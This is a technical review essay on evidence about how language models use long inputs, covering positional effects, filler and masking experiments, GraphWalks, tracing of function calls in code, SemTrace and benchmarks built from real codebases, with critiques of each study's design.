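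Chroma's experiment does not quite show that input size itself is the main cause of the decline. Chroma draws that conclusion because the question and the needle stayed fixed while only the amount of irrelevant text changed. But it chose needles that blend into the themes of the surrounding essays, so each added essay could also bring more passages that resemble the answer and compete with it.

### Moving the whole problem

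Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task itself. They took word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and put each one either at the end of the input or in the middle, with filler on both sides. They used three kinds of filler: other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, GSM8K problems without solutions, and prose from Wikipedia and the news. They ran 50 problems for each combination of position, filler and length. With worked solutions as filler, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by these numbers of percentage points:

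| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −2 | +2 |

At 64K, Qwen solved 94% of the problems at the end of the input and none in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 98% in both places. With only 50 problems per cell, differences of about 10 points may be chance, but the difference between these two models is far too large for that. The general claim that language models use the middle of their input poorly is therefore wrong for several of these models and badly understates the problem for others.

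The wrong answers help explain the drops. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, where small whole numbers often match by chance. So the models had often answered a filler problem instead. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues used news and encyclopaedia prose as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash gained 2 points at 64K instead of losing 88. Of the five older models, only Qwen still had a statistically clear drop, of about 30 points. For most of the older models, then, placing the problem in the middle hurt accuracy mainly when the filler contained other problems to answer.

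Unanswered problems lowered accuracy more than any other filler. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost no accuracy when the filler was worked solutions, but lost 22 points at the longest setting when it was unanswered problems. All four newer models also lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and length. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end of an 8K input brought every model back to within 4 points of its normal score. Adding the copy in the middle was less reliable, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen at 4%.

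These results fit two explanations. The models may process the middle of the input poorly, or they may process it well enough but default to the last question because it is unclear which of many to answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not fully separate the two. The second is less of a concern for programmers, who usually put their request at the end. The middle of a coding prompt contains evidence, such as the file that defines `LIMIT`, and the experiment did not vary the positions of the evidence and the question separately.

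### Length with nothing in it

If distance alone hurts performance, a model should do worse even when the extra text is blank. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting short problems into evidence and a question and inserting up to 30,000 tokens between them. The problems included grade-school maths, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, short programming tasks, and a task that gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

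The first experiment used ordinary essays as filler and checked whether the models could still find the evidence. In a separate run, each model had to recite the evidence and the question, and only an exact match counted as correct. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Next they replaced the essays with spaces. Llama's accuracy on the variable sums still fell by 48% with 30,000 spaces, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 30%. One of their examples, which is very close to tracing a variable in code, states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces, it correctly works out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it responds that it cannot find x3 because it does not have the value of x2.

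Their last version used masking, which stops the model from attending to the filler at all while leaving the position numbers as they were. The model then sees only the evidence and the question, but they are up to 30,000 positions apart. In terms of attention, this creates distance without dilution. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 masked tokens:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
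|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | −50.0 | −34.0 |
| Grade-school maths | −19.6 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | −21.1 | −11.8 |
| Short programs | −50.0 | −7.9 |

This looks like strong support for the distance explanation. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes it by adding a control that Du and colleagues did not have, which is neutral text that the model can see. The task was to recall a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from an input of up to 32,000 tokens. The filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the results were:

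| Filler around the sentence | Probability of the right answer, relative to a short input (median) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 99.6% | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 30% | 48–54% |
| Other sentences about secret codes | 0.9% | 11–21% across 8,000–32,000 tokens |

The probabilities in the first two rows are for the random-number filler. Visible filler did almost no harm, although it creates the same distance as masked filler and adds some competition. If distance were the problem, it should have done at least as much harm as masked filler. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a long empty gap in the position numbers, which never occurs in training, and that this unfamiliar input causes the loss. Blank space seems to be unfamiliar too. On MMLU questions, about 4,000 tokens of spaces cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text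 cut it only to 57.5%.

Liu's argument is convincing for lookups but narrower than the title suggests. The main experiments used a single recall task and models with at most 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, the visible filler did not exceed about 4,000 tokens, so whether long stretches of neutral text harm reasoning remains open. The essay result from Du and colleagues also still stands, since essays are neither blank nor masked, although they can distract.

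The last row of the table has a different weakness. Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, all five models scored between 97% and 100% when there were no such sentences, and between 25% and 52% when there was at least one. At 32,000 tokens, an input had about 50 such sentences on average, and nothing in the text indicated which code was correct, so a model could hardly do well. Code usually settles such conflicts. If a test file sets `LIMIT = 500` and `config.py` sets `LIMIT = 50`, the import line in `store.py` determines which one applies, so a model can find the right answer by following the import.

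Liu also measured attention in the same trials. In each model, he picked the eight heads that attended most to the key sentence in a short input and tracked how much weight they gave it in longer ones. The logarithm of that weight explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the input's length explained at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. So a model can apparently lose much of its attention on the relevant text without visible effect, then fail suddenly. These results are correlational, because Liu did not alter the attention weights to see whether the answers changed.

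Larger models lost less accuracy in these experiments. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right with up to 30,000 blank tokens, though GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems. For models that do lose accuracy, Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant evidence, then giving it only that recitation and the question in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also helped slightly without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a little of the gain may be unrelated to length. The method only works when the model can identify the evidence, which is easy for one maths problem and much harder for a chain of function calls.

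### Keeping track of order

In all of these tests, a model has to find something by its content. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to find things by their place in a list, and found errors even in inputs so short that distance can hardly matter. Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong letter 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four. It was wrong most of the time when shown two lines of code and asked for the second-to-last line, which is the first.

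The tests used lists of 5, 10 and 20 letters or words, with three solved examples before each question to make the format clear. Counting forward was much easier than counting back. With 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B found the nth item from the start 83.9% of the time and the nth from the end 16.1% of the time. The same model gave the length of a list correctly in every case, so the failure seems to be in converting "second from the end" into a position in the list rather than in counting.

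In the main tests, the models had to answer immediately. Letting them reason for 256 tokens first made little difference to the smallest models, but it raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 63% to 94%. This makes the problem less worrying for coding assistants that reason before answering, although even the larger models still often made mistakes when counting back.

The researchers then tried training. They built a set of exercises on positions in lists, code and ordinary text, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. They tested the result on Python expressions that the training had not included:

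| Expression | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward index | `xs[3]` | 93% | 99% |
| Backward index | `xs[-3]` | 17% | 71% |
| Arithmetic in the index | `xs[1+2]` | 22% | 68% |
| Index after another operation | `sorted(xs)[3]` | 23% | 72% |
| Nested index | `xs[xs[3]]` | 6% | 44% |
| All five | | 32.2% | 70.8% |

The nested index is a two-step dependency in a single expression, since the model has to look up one value and use it to look up another. It was the hardest kind before and after training, even though no part of the list was more than a few dozen tokens away. This clearly supports the reasoning explanation, at least when a small model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The large improvement from training also suggests that the original model had been trained on too few such exercises, and that its architecture was not the main obstacle.

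Order matters in code because a program can assign to the same variable several times, and a reader has to know which assignment came last before a given line. In `place`, the relevant value of `n` is 55, not the 45 passed in. Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests something similar over long distances. OpenAI's version hides two, four or eight identical requests in a long synthetic conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to, for example, the third one. Matching on content can't distinguish identical requests, so the model also has to track their order. Liu cites earlier work on a closely related failure, in which a model reads a text that repeatedly updates a value and has to give the latest one. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of updates grew, because the old values interfered with the new one.

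### GraphWalks: a long list of arrows

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4.1 in 2025, comes closest of these tests to tracing calls in a program. It fills the input with a directed graph, meaning a set of points, or nodes, with arrows between them. The name of each node is a string of hexadecimal digits with no meaning. A tiny version would look like this:

```
3f2a -> 9c41
07be -> d518
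3f2a -> 07be
d518 -> 66e0
9c41 -> d518
07be -> 3f2a
```

In one kind of question, the model has to find a node's parents, which are the nodes with an arrow pointing to it. The parents of `d518` are `07be` and `9c41`. If each node were a function and each arrow a call, a node's parents would be the functions that call it. Finding them takes only one step, but the model has to check the whole list because a parent could be on any line.

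The other kind asks for a breadth-first search, which explores the graph one level at a time from a starting node. If the search starts at `3f2a`, the first level is `9c41` and `07be`. The second is `d518`, which both point to. The arrow from `07be` back to `3f2a` adds no new node, because the search has already visited `3f2a`. The third level is `66e0`. In a program, these levels would be the functions one, two and three calls away. This is a multi-hop task, because the model cannot tell which lines matter for the third level until it has worked out the second.

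An early mistake can therefore cause later ones. A model that misses the arrow from `d518` to `66e0` loses only `66e0`, but one that misses an early arrow can lose every node reachable only through it. A model that found each arrow 97% of the time would reach a node three levels down 91% of the time if only one path led there.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model found):

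```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If a model gave only `07be` as the parent of `d518`, its precision would be 100% and its recall 50%, for an F1 of 67. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, gives these scores:

| Question and input length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
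| Parents, 256K tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256K tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1M tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The scores for the Claude models are averages of five runs. The gap between them and GPT-5.5 is less reliable, since Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement and changed the test for its own models. Anthropic's version gives full marks for an empty answer when the right answer is empty, while the published scoring gives zero. It also asks for nodes at exactly a given depth, while the published wording could mean all nodes up to that depth. Outsiders cannot repeat the longest tests through Anthropic's public interface, because the problems exceed its million-token limit.

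The parents scores at 256K are surprisingly high given the theory of dilution. Every line in the input has the same format as the relevant lines and so competes with them for attention, yet Mythos 5 found nearly every parent. In four of its five runs, it missed only one node in one problem. Whatever attention decay this model has, it does not prevent exact matching across 256K tokens.

Breadth-first search scores are lower than parents scores at the same length, by about 9 points for Mythos 5 and 13 for Opus 4.8. Both questions use the same kind of list, so this difference reflects the extra steps more than the size of the input. Opus 4.8 also scored about 16 points lower on parents, a one-step question, at 1M tokens than at 256K. But a longer input here means a larger graph. Before these scores existed, Chroma had criticised GraphWalks because the task gets harder as the input gets longer,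 which makes it difficult to say how much of the decline comes from length alone. A fairer test would keep the graph the same and pad the input with neutral text.

At 1M tokens, Mythos 5 scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on breadth-first search and 14 points higher on the parents task. If there were a fixed limit on what attention can do at that distance, two models from the same company in the same year would not differ this much.

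Two later Anthropic reports, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), include only ProgramBench under long context. In ProgramBench, a coding agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation, and both reports justify the choice by its closeness to practical work. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also covers GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, has no row for GraphWalks or MRCR. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern at other developers. They looked for seven families of long-context tests in the main results tables for four 2026 models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu and found none, while all four tables included coding-agent tests. Coding-agent tests are closer to what customers need, but a low score on one could come from poor planning, a bad search or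 a programming error, so they are much weaker evidence of whether a model can follow links across a long input.

### When nobody has drawn the arrows

GraphWalks lists the graph's arrows for the model, one per line, and gives each node a unique name that is always spelled the same way. If the three-file program were written in this format, the input would contain the line `place -> cap`, and the model would only have to find it. A plain text search could also find that line, and a few lines of code could do the whole breadth-first search without error.

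Source code contains no such line. A reader has to derive the arrow from the expression `cap(n)` and the import that identifies which `cap` it means. With dynamic dispatch, the right arrow also depends on what kind of object the program created earlier. GraphWalks also tests only which nodes connect, not what value passes along an arrow, so a model could score 100 without working out that `cap` returns 50. The graph would also leave out `LIMIT`, as any call graph would.

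Chroma describes a test, Latent List, that gives some idea of how much the need to interpret code adds to the difficulty of long input. The model has to follow a fixed number of operations on a Python list, and filler code makes the input longer. Filler made of print statements does less harm than filler made of operations that change the list and then undo the change, though neither affects the final result. A model can easily recognize that a print statement doesn't change the list, but it has to work out what the other operations do before it can ignore them.

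In other ways, code is easier than GraphWalks. Names such as `cap` and `LIMIT` carry meaning, import lines show which file to look in, and most of a repository is plainly irrelevant to any one question. A model that scores 68 on breadth-first search over a million tokens of random digits could do better on a million tokens of well-organised code.

Interpreting code can easily be harder for a model than following dependencies over long distances. Suppose a model follows explicit arrows perfectly but identifies only 90% of the arrows in real code correctly. It would get a chain of three calls right 73% of the time, however short the program. Claude Opus 4.6 made its mistake about the Java `close` method in a benchmark of short programs, where dependencies span only short distances.

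## Experiments that bury a function in unrelated code

GraphWalks gives a model its arrows ready-made. A test closer to real programs writes each arrow as a Python function call, scatters the functions among unrelated ones, and asks what one of them returns. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, built such a test at Apple. With shorter names than theirs, it looks like this:

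```python
def tok_31():
    return bex_74()

# ... many unrelated functions ...

def bex_74():
    return "qmwzurkdpa"

assert tok_31() ==
```

The model has to finish the last line. `tok_31` calls `bex_74`, so the answer is the string that `bex_74` returns. This is about the simplest possible dependency between functions, a call and a returned value with no arithmetic or shared constant. The real test uses long, random names, so a model can't have seen the functions in training or guess what they do.

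### Following a chain of calls

The test has four versions. In the one-step version, the function in the last line returns the string itself. The two-step version adds one call, as above, and the three-step version adds another. In the concatenation version, the function calls two others and joins their strings. Assogba and Ren filled the rest of the prompt, up to 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with functions from HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. Each prompt also contained zero, one or five look-alike functions, which have random names and pass random strings around as the relevant functions do.

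The experiments covered six open models with 1 to 15.5 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Models were scored by accuracy@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right. This is a generous measure. If every prompt were equally hard, a score of 90% would mean that a single attempt succeeds about 54% of the time.

Without look-alikes, some models scored almost perfectly even on three steps. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B got 100% at 2,000 tokens and 99.3% at 8,000. But such a prompt contains only one function that returns a random string, so a model can find the answer without following any calls. Five look-alikes make this shortcut unreliable. These are the scores with five:

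| Model | One step, 2K tokens | One step, 8K | Three steps, 2K | Three steps, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-7B | 99.9 | 99.1 | 41.2 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 99.3 | 96.8 | 69.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.3 | 89.4 |

All four models could find a function by its exact name at either length, but they scored much lower on the three-step task. Small errors adding up can't explain the difference. Three lookups in a row, each as reliable as GPT-4o-mini's single lookup at 8,000 tokens, would give about 88% on this measure if the attempts were independent, but GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5%. So most of the difficulty seems to lie in connecting one lookup to the next.

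Scores also fall as the context gets longer. Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the number of look-alikes stays at five and only the programming exercises increase, but GPT-4o-mini loses 25 points on three-step tasks and DeepSeekCoder loses 22. This is some of the most direct support for the common claim, because the models lose track of a link between functions. The context limit doesn't explain the drop, since 8,000 tokens fill only about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's window. The extra code adds both distance and competition for attention, so the scores can't show which of them caused the drop.

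Some of the scores may also overstate how well the models track calls. In both sample prompts with five look-alikes that Assogba and Ren print, three functions return a random string. Picking one of those three strings at random on each attempt would score 70%, so DeepSeekCoder's 69.7% is not evidence that it followed the calls. But the models weren't simply guessing among these strings. Only about a fifth of the wrong answers were strings from look-alikes, and the average wrong answer had almost nothing in common with the right one.

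Joining two strings was the hardest version for nearly every model. At 8,000 tokens, averaged over the three look-alike settings, GPT-4o scored 92.9%, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.2%, and no open model scored above 25%. A third of the wrong answers contained just one of the two strings. This difficulty matters for real code because functions often combine the results of several calls.

### The order of definitions

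In the example above, `tok_31` comes before the function it calls. Assogba and Ren call this a forward reference. Python gives the same result in either order, but the models did not. These are the two-step scores at 2,000 tokens, with five look-alikes:

| Model | Called function comes first | Calling function comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.1 | 21.1 |
| StarCoderBase-7B | 90.0 | 38.1 |
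| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 85.5 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 83.7 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.4 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The abstract reports that performance falls by up to a factor of two, but Mistral's falls by a factor of nearly three. GPT-4o's score barely falls here, though at 8,000 tokens it drops from 96.2% to 83.9%.

Assogba and Ren say they don't know the cause, but they hypothesise that causal attention favours carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. The causal mask could plausibly have this effect, because a token's query, key and value cannot include information from later text (*Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, 2025). If `bex_74` comes first, `tok_31` can pick up its string, and the last line then needs only one lookup. In the reverse order, the model has to follow the whole chain while producing the answer. This account is an inference from how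 the mask works, because Assogba and Ren did not look inside the models.

The mask doesn't neatly explain the three-step results. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both scored lowest with no forward references, the order that should have been easiest. GPT-4o-mini scored 39.4% with none, 56.3% with one and 50.4% with two, while GPT-4o scored 85.2%, 91.0% and 86.8%. StarCoderBase-7B followed the expected pattern, and at 4,000 tokens its score fell from 65.4% with no forward references to 20.5% with two. So the mask may explain much of the loss in the small models, but something else affects the stronger ones.

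The distance between the two functions had a less consistent effect. In the two-step test, the StarCoderBase models lost accuracy as the functions moved apart only when there was a forward reference. DeepSeekCoder did well when the functions were very close together or at opposite ends of the prompt, and worse in between. The accuracy of the GPT-4o models changed little. A general decay of attention with distance would not produce three such different patterns.

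Assogba and Ren recovered much of the lost accuracy, without changing the models or moving any code, by adding a comment above each function that listed the functions it calls and those that call it. Averaged over all eight models, this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 76.8% on the three-step task and from 23.3% to 36.4% on the concatenation task. StarCoderBase-7B went from 39.0% to 87.2% on the three-step task. Most of the gain came from naming the callers. A list of callers alone, with no explanation of what the names meant, raised the three-step average to 72.9%.

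Part of this gain reflects an easier task. The comments covered the whole chain, so the one above the string-returning function named the function in the last line, which reduced a three-step problem to nearly a single lookup. Assogba and Ren also tried comments that named only the next function in the chain, so the model still had to follow each step. With no forward references, those comments raised the average from 48.6% to 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for the full version. Spelling out each link therefore helps even when the model still has to connect them. Distance alone doesn't explain this improvement, because the comments make the prompt longer.

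The two-step results suggest that pasting files into a prompt works better with the deepest dependencies first. In real files, though, a called function may sit above or below its caller, and two functions may call each other. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a way to test how order affects coding agents working in whole repositories. The method randomly shuffles the functions, classes and methods within each file, but keeps any definition that Python needs at load time ahead of the code that needs it. The program behaves as before, so any change in an agent's success would come from the order.

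### Beyond the sliding window

Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B use sliding-window attention with a 4,096-token window. On the one-step task, both scored 99.8% with 4,000 tokens of input. At 8,000 tokens, Mistral fell to 46.4% and StarCoder2 to 68.1%, while every model with full attention stayed at 98.5% or above. The failures occurred when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens from the last line.

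Mistral's developers said that content relayed through successive layers could in theory reach 131,000 tokens. In practice, the model could not retrieve a ten-letter string from 5,000 tokens back. Assogba and Ren confirmed that the attention window was the cause by changing it to 2,048 and then 8,192 tokens, which moved the point of failure accordingly. Even with the larger window, accuracy began to decline once the distance to the function reached about 60% of the prompt's length, though it did not fall to zero.

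This is the clearest distance failure in these experiments, and it comes from a design choice that only some models have. It resembles a capacity failure because the code is in the input but the model cannot access it directly.

### Copying a function and predicting its output

The functions in Assogba and Ren's test only pass a string along, but tracing real code usually means working out what a function does to its input. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic recall, the ability to work out what code in the model's input does when it runs, from lexical recall, the ability to reproduce that code word for word. For example, repeating the lines of a sorting function takes lexical recall, while predicting what it does to a particular list takes semantic recall.

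The experiments tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. Each prompt contained one target function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated Python functions of about 200 tokens each, for a total of roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The target appeared at one of 11 evenly spaced positions, and the question appeared both before and after the code.

In the lexical recall test, every line began with a random six-digit key, and models had to reproduce the function between two given keys. The six leading models did so more than 95% of the time, wherever the function appeared in the input. Some of the smaller models were less consistent, and DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite did worse when the function was in the middle.

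In the first test of semantic recall, models had to give the output of a function on a given input, using functions from CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. Accuracy now depended on the function's position in the prompt, and the median drop from a model's best position to its worst was 53%. The worst positions were about 60–80% of the way through the prompt. The effect already appeared at 4,000 tokens.

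CRUXEval functions often do familiar things, such as sorting or counting letters, so Štorek and colleagues wrote a second test that leaves nothing to guess. Each SemTrace function takes a number `x`, fills a list with sums and returns the list. In their example, `x` is 81 and the function has four assignments, in this order:

| Assignment | Result for x = 81 | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| `arr[0] = x - 43` | 38 | first |
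| `arr[2] = x - 65` | 16 | third |
| `arr[1] = x + 88` | 169 | second |
| `arr[3] = x - 74` | 7 | fourth |

The function returns `[38, 169, 16, 7]`. A model that writes the results in the order of the lines swaps 16 and 169. Each line adds or subtracts a random amount with 200 possible values, and a function has 4 to 10 such lines. A model that guessed every amount would get a four-line function right less than once in a billion tries.

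Without filler, SemTrace was easier than CRUXEval for the stronger models. GPT-4.1 scored 100%, DeepSeek Coder V2 96%, Llama 3.3 70B 87% and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B 85%. With filler, the median drop across positions rose to 93%. With 80 unrelated functions, Qwen's accuracy fell 53 points from its best position to its worst, a 91% drop, which implies scores of about 58% and 5%. The 58% is still well below its 85% without filler, so some of the loss did not depend on the function's position.

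The 93% is a relative loss, which can make small changes look large. Codestral 22B and Gemma 3 27B fell to zero, but they had scored only 23% and 12% without filler. When Štorek and colleagues gave credit for each correct number in the list, accuracy fell less steeply, which means that the models often applied some lines correctly and missed others. Gemma and Llama models also wrote `81-43` instead of 38 more often when the function was near the middle, although the instructions forbade it. A model that answers this way has found the right line and matched `x` to 81 but has not done the subtraction.

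Štorek and colleagues conclude that failures to find the code cannot explain the loss, since the models could copy it from any position. That is probably right, but the two tasks differ in more than whether the model has to understand the code. In the copying task, the question gives a unique key for the first line, and each word the model writes helps it find the next. The SemTrace answer is only a few numbers long, so the model has to locate the lines, put them in order and do the arithmetic with hardly any text of its own to build on.

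### Guessing from familiar patterns

CRUXEval showed a smaller drop than SemTrace, and Štorek and colleagues suspected that models were making up for code they could not use well by recognising common patterns. They tested this by deleting lines. A model that relies on the code in front of it should fail when a line is missing, while one that recognises a familiar routine may still give the original answer. They deleted lines from the CRUXEval functions in every combination, which gave 71,994 incomplete functions, and measured how much accuracy each task lost:

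```
sensitivity = average of (accuracy on whole function − accuracy on cut function)
                         / accuracy on whole function
```

If a model answers correctly for 60% of the whole functions and 30% of the cut ones, its sensitivity is 0.5. A reader who needed every line to answer would score close to 1.

For comparison, the Python interpreter also ran the cut functions. Deleting a single line lowered its accuracy by 76 percentage points, and with more than 20% of the lines missing, it almost never gave the original output. With half the lines missing, the language models lost only about 60% of their accuracy at predicting outputs and 44% at predicting inputs, so many of their correct answers on CRUXEval evidently don't require the whole function.

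The interpreter is a harsh standard, however. If the line `total = 0` is missing, Python stops with an error, while a programmer would guess what belongs there. Filling a gap sensibly is different from ignoring a line that is present. Still, the result is a warning about benchmarks made from ordinary code. In the three-file example, a model could guess that `cap` limits its input without reading the function, but the guess would be wrong if `cap` rounded its input instead.

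### GPT-4.1 and longer sums

GPT-4.1 was the exception, with nearly perfect accuracy on SemTrace at every position, although it lost accuracy on CRUXEval when the function was in the middle. Štorek and colleagues then gave it larger numbers, with 80 unrelated functions around the target. It was still nearly perfect with three-digit numbers. It lost up to 31 points with four-digit numbers when the function was near the middle, and up to 43% of its accuracy with six-digit numbers.

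Their explanation is that GPT-4.1 had memorised small sums, so it only had to look up a line and recall a stored result. That is plausible for two-digit numbers but less so for three-digit numbers, which form hundreds of thousands of pairs. A simpler explanation is that the model has to find the lines and add the numbers within the same limited number of layers. Small sums leave enough layers for the search, while larger ones may not.

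Either way, the four-digit function was no farther from the question than the two-digit one, and the filler was the same in kind and amount, so distance alone would have affected both. GPT-4.1 failed when it had to both retrieve a function from the middle of the prompt and do something hard with it.

SemTrace tests whether a model can carry out work inside one function from up to about 8,000 tokens away, not whether it can follow links between functions. The target function calls nothing, and its lines don't depend on each other. The only value the model has to bring in from outside the function is `x`, which the question gives. A drop in performance on this task makes it likely that models would also do worse at tracing several scattered functions, but Štorek and colleagues did not test that. Assogba and Ren did test links between functions, but only up to 8,000 tokens and with functions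 that compute nothing.

### Questions about real codebases

Benchmarks built from real repositories test much longer inputs but give less control over what causes a failure. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tests code comprehension and repair with inputs of up to a million tokens. As the input grew, accuracy fell from 29% to 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70.2% to 40% for Qwen2.5. *LONGCODEU* (2025) compares how well models understand different aspects of long code. Models did best at recognising functions and reading documentation, less well at understanding the inside of a function, and worst at relations between functions. They found it harder to work out which function depends on which than to find functions with related meanings. This ranking fits the common claim that models are weakest at tracking links between functions, but the tasks also differ in difficulty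 when the code is short.

In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) extended LongCodeBench's Python questions to Java and COBOL, an old language still widely used in finance and government. The Java set has 114 questions about four large public projects, including Elasticsearch and Kafka. One of the two COBOL sets comes from the program that prices hospital services for Medicare, and many of its questions require following a variable through several parts of that program. Inputs ranged from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and up to about a million for Java. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B.

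The original questions offer four answers to choose from. Maharaj and colleagues shuffled the options in one condition and removed them in another, where a second language model judged the free-form answer. Accuracy fell in nearly every case, often steeply:

| Code and input length | Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 32K | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5 | 42.5 |
| Python, 512K | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6 | 44.7 |
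| Medicare COBOL, 32K | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 62.3 |
| Medicare COBOL, 512K | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 32.0 |
| Java, 128K | GPT-4o | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| Java, 1,024K | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7 | 69.3 |

Guessing among four options explains only part of the gap. If Claude knew the answer to 74% of the Python questions and guessed the rest, it would score 80.5%, and 74% is still far above 42.5%. The options must have helped in other ways, for example by naming the function or behaviour to look for. A user who asks an assistant why an order total is wrong doesn't supply such options. Some of the gap may also come from a strict judge or from questions that allow more than one reasonable answer.

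Input length had less effect than whether the questions came with answer options. The Java results are the most useful for comparing lengths because they use the same questions at every length. With options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1% at both 32,000 and 1,024,000 tokens. Without options, its score fell from 64.0% to 53.5% over the same range, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.3%. Some models fell sharply, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped from 89.5% at 32,000 tokens to 65.8% at 128,000 with options.

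Scores that stay flat as unrelated code is added are encouraging only if the models needed the code to answer. The models may have known some answers from training, since all four Java projects are well known and public, and about a quarter of the questions concern documentation comments or packaging. Maharaj and colleagues don't report scores without any code, which would have shown how many answers the models already knew.

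### Recency and distraction in large inputs

For a more controlled test, Maharaj and colleagues took the snippet needed to answer a question and placed it at the start, middle or end of unrelated code. These are the scores without options at 128,000 tokens:

| Model and language | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4-8B, COBOL | 20.0 | 32.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, COBOL | 40.0 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
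| Qwen3-30B-thinking, COBOL | 69.3 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Granite-4-8B, Java | 39.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Java | 52.6 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking, Java | 62.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Granite and Llama did best when the snippet was at the end and worst when it was at the start, which is a recency bias rather than the U-shaped curve. The difference from SemTrace may come from the prompts. Štorek and colleagues repeated the question before the code, so a function near the start was close to a copy of the question.

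The drop was larger in COBOL than in Java for both models. Position in the input is the same in either language, so a model's familiarity with the language must affect how well it uses distant code. Maharaj and colleagues similarly call effective context length "language-dependent". Granite's 49-point gap in COBOL is far too large to be chance. Llama's 11-point gap in Java is less certain, with only 114 questions.

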